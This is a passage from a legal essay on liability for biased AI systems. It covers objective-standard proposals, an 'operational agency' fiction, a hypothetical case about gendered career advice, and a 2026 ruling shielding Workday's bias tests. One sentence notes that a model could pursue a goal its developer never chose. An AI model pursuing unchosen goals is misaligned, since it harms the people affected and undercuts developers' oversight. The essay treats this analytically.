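If claimants must prove an intention and the software has none, companies could reduce their legal risk by replacing employees with software. To prevent this, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that the law should hold the people and companies that design and use AI programs to objective standards, such as reasonable care. In their view, using a program should not lower anyone's duty of care. They accept that the programs have no intentions, and compare them to agents who act for a principal, as an employee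 acts for an employer.

This approach makes most of the philosophical dispute about machine intention irrelevant to liability. A court would ask what a reasonable developer would have done about gendered career advice, as it would in an ordinary negligence case. The approach is less suited to wrongs that are serious because of the reasons behind them. Most people would want a court to distinguish a company that carelessly lets its model favour men from one that designs it to do so, even if they cause the same harm.

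Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, keep more of the traditional concepts. They propose a legal fiction in which courts examine three observable features of an AI system: its goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict as a proxy for foresight, and its safety measures as a proxy for a standard of care. These features serve as evidence about the humans behind the system, which does not itself become a legal person. A diagram of causes and effects then helps to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users.

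In the dancer's case, evidence about safety measures would probably be the most useful. A court could ask whether the developer had tested for indirect cues, such as a remembered sport, as well as explicit labels. Evidence of goal-directedness would be less useful because the result depends on which goals an expert witness decides to test. It may also mislead, because a model could pursue a goal that its developer never chose, and the company's fault would then lie in poor testing rather than in any purpose.

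All of these proposals depend on evidence that companies hold. In May 2026 the court in *Mobley* refused to give the claimants data from Workday's bias tests, after accepting that the company's lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice, though the underlying data may still be available. Swisher warns that the ruling encourages companies to run such tests through their lawyers, and reports that law firms already recommend this. Swisher would require companies to assess high-stakes systems before release, disclose the results to a regulator and justify any output that reveals too much about a protected trait. Developers could then no longer keep evidence of a model's bias confidential while claimants had to prove that bias themselves.
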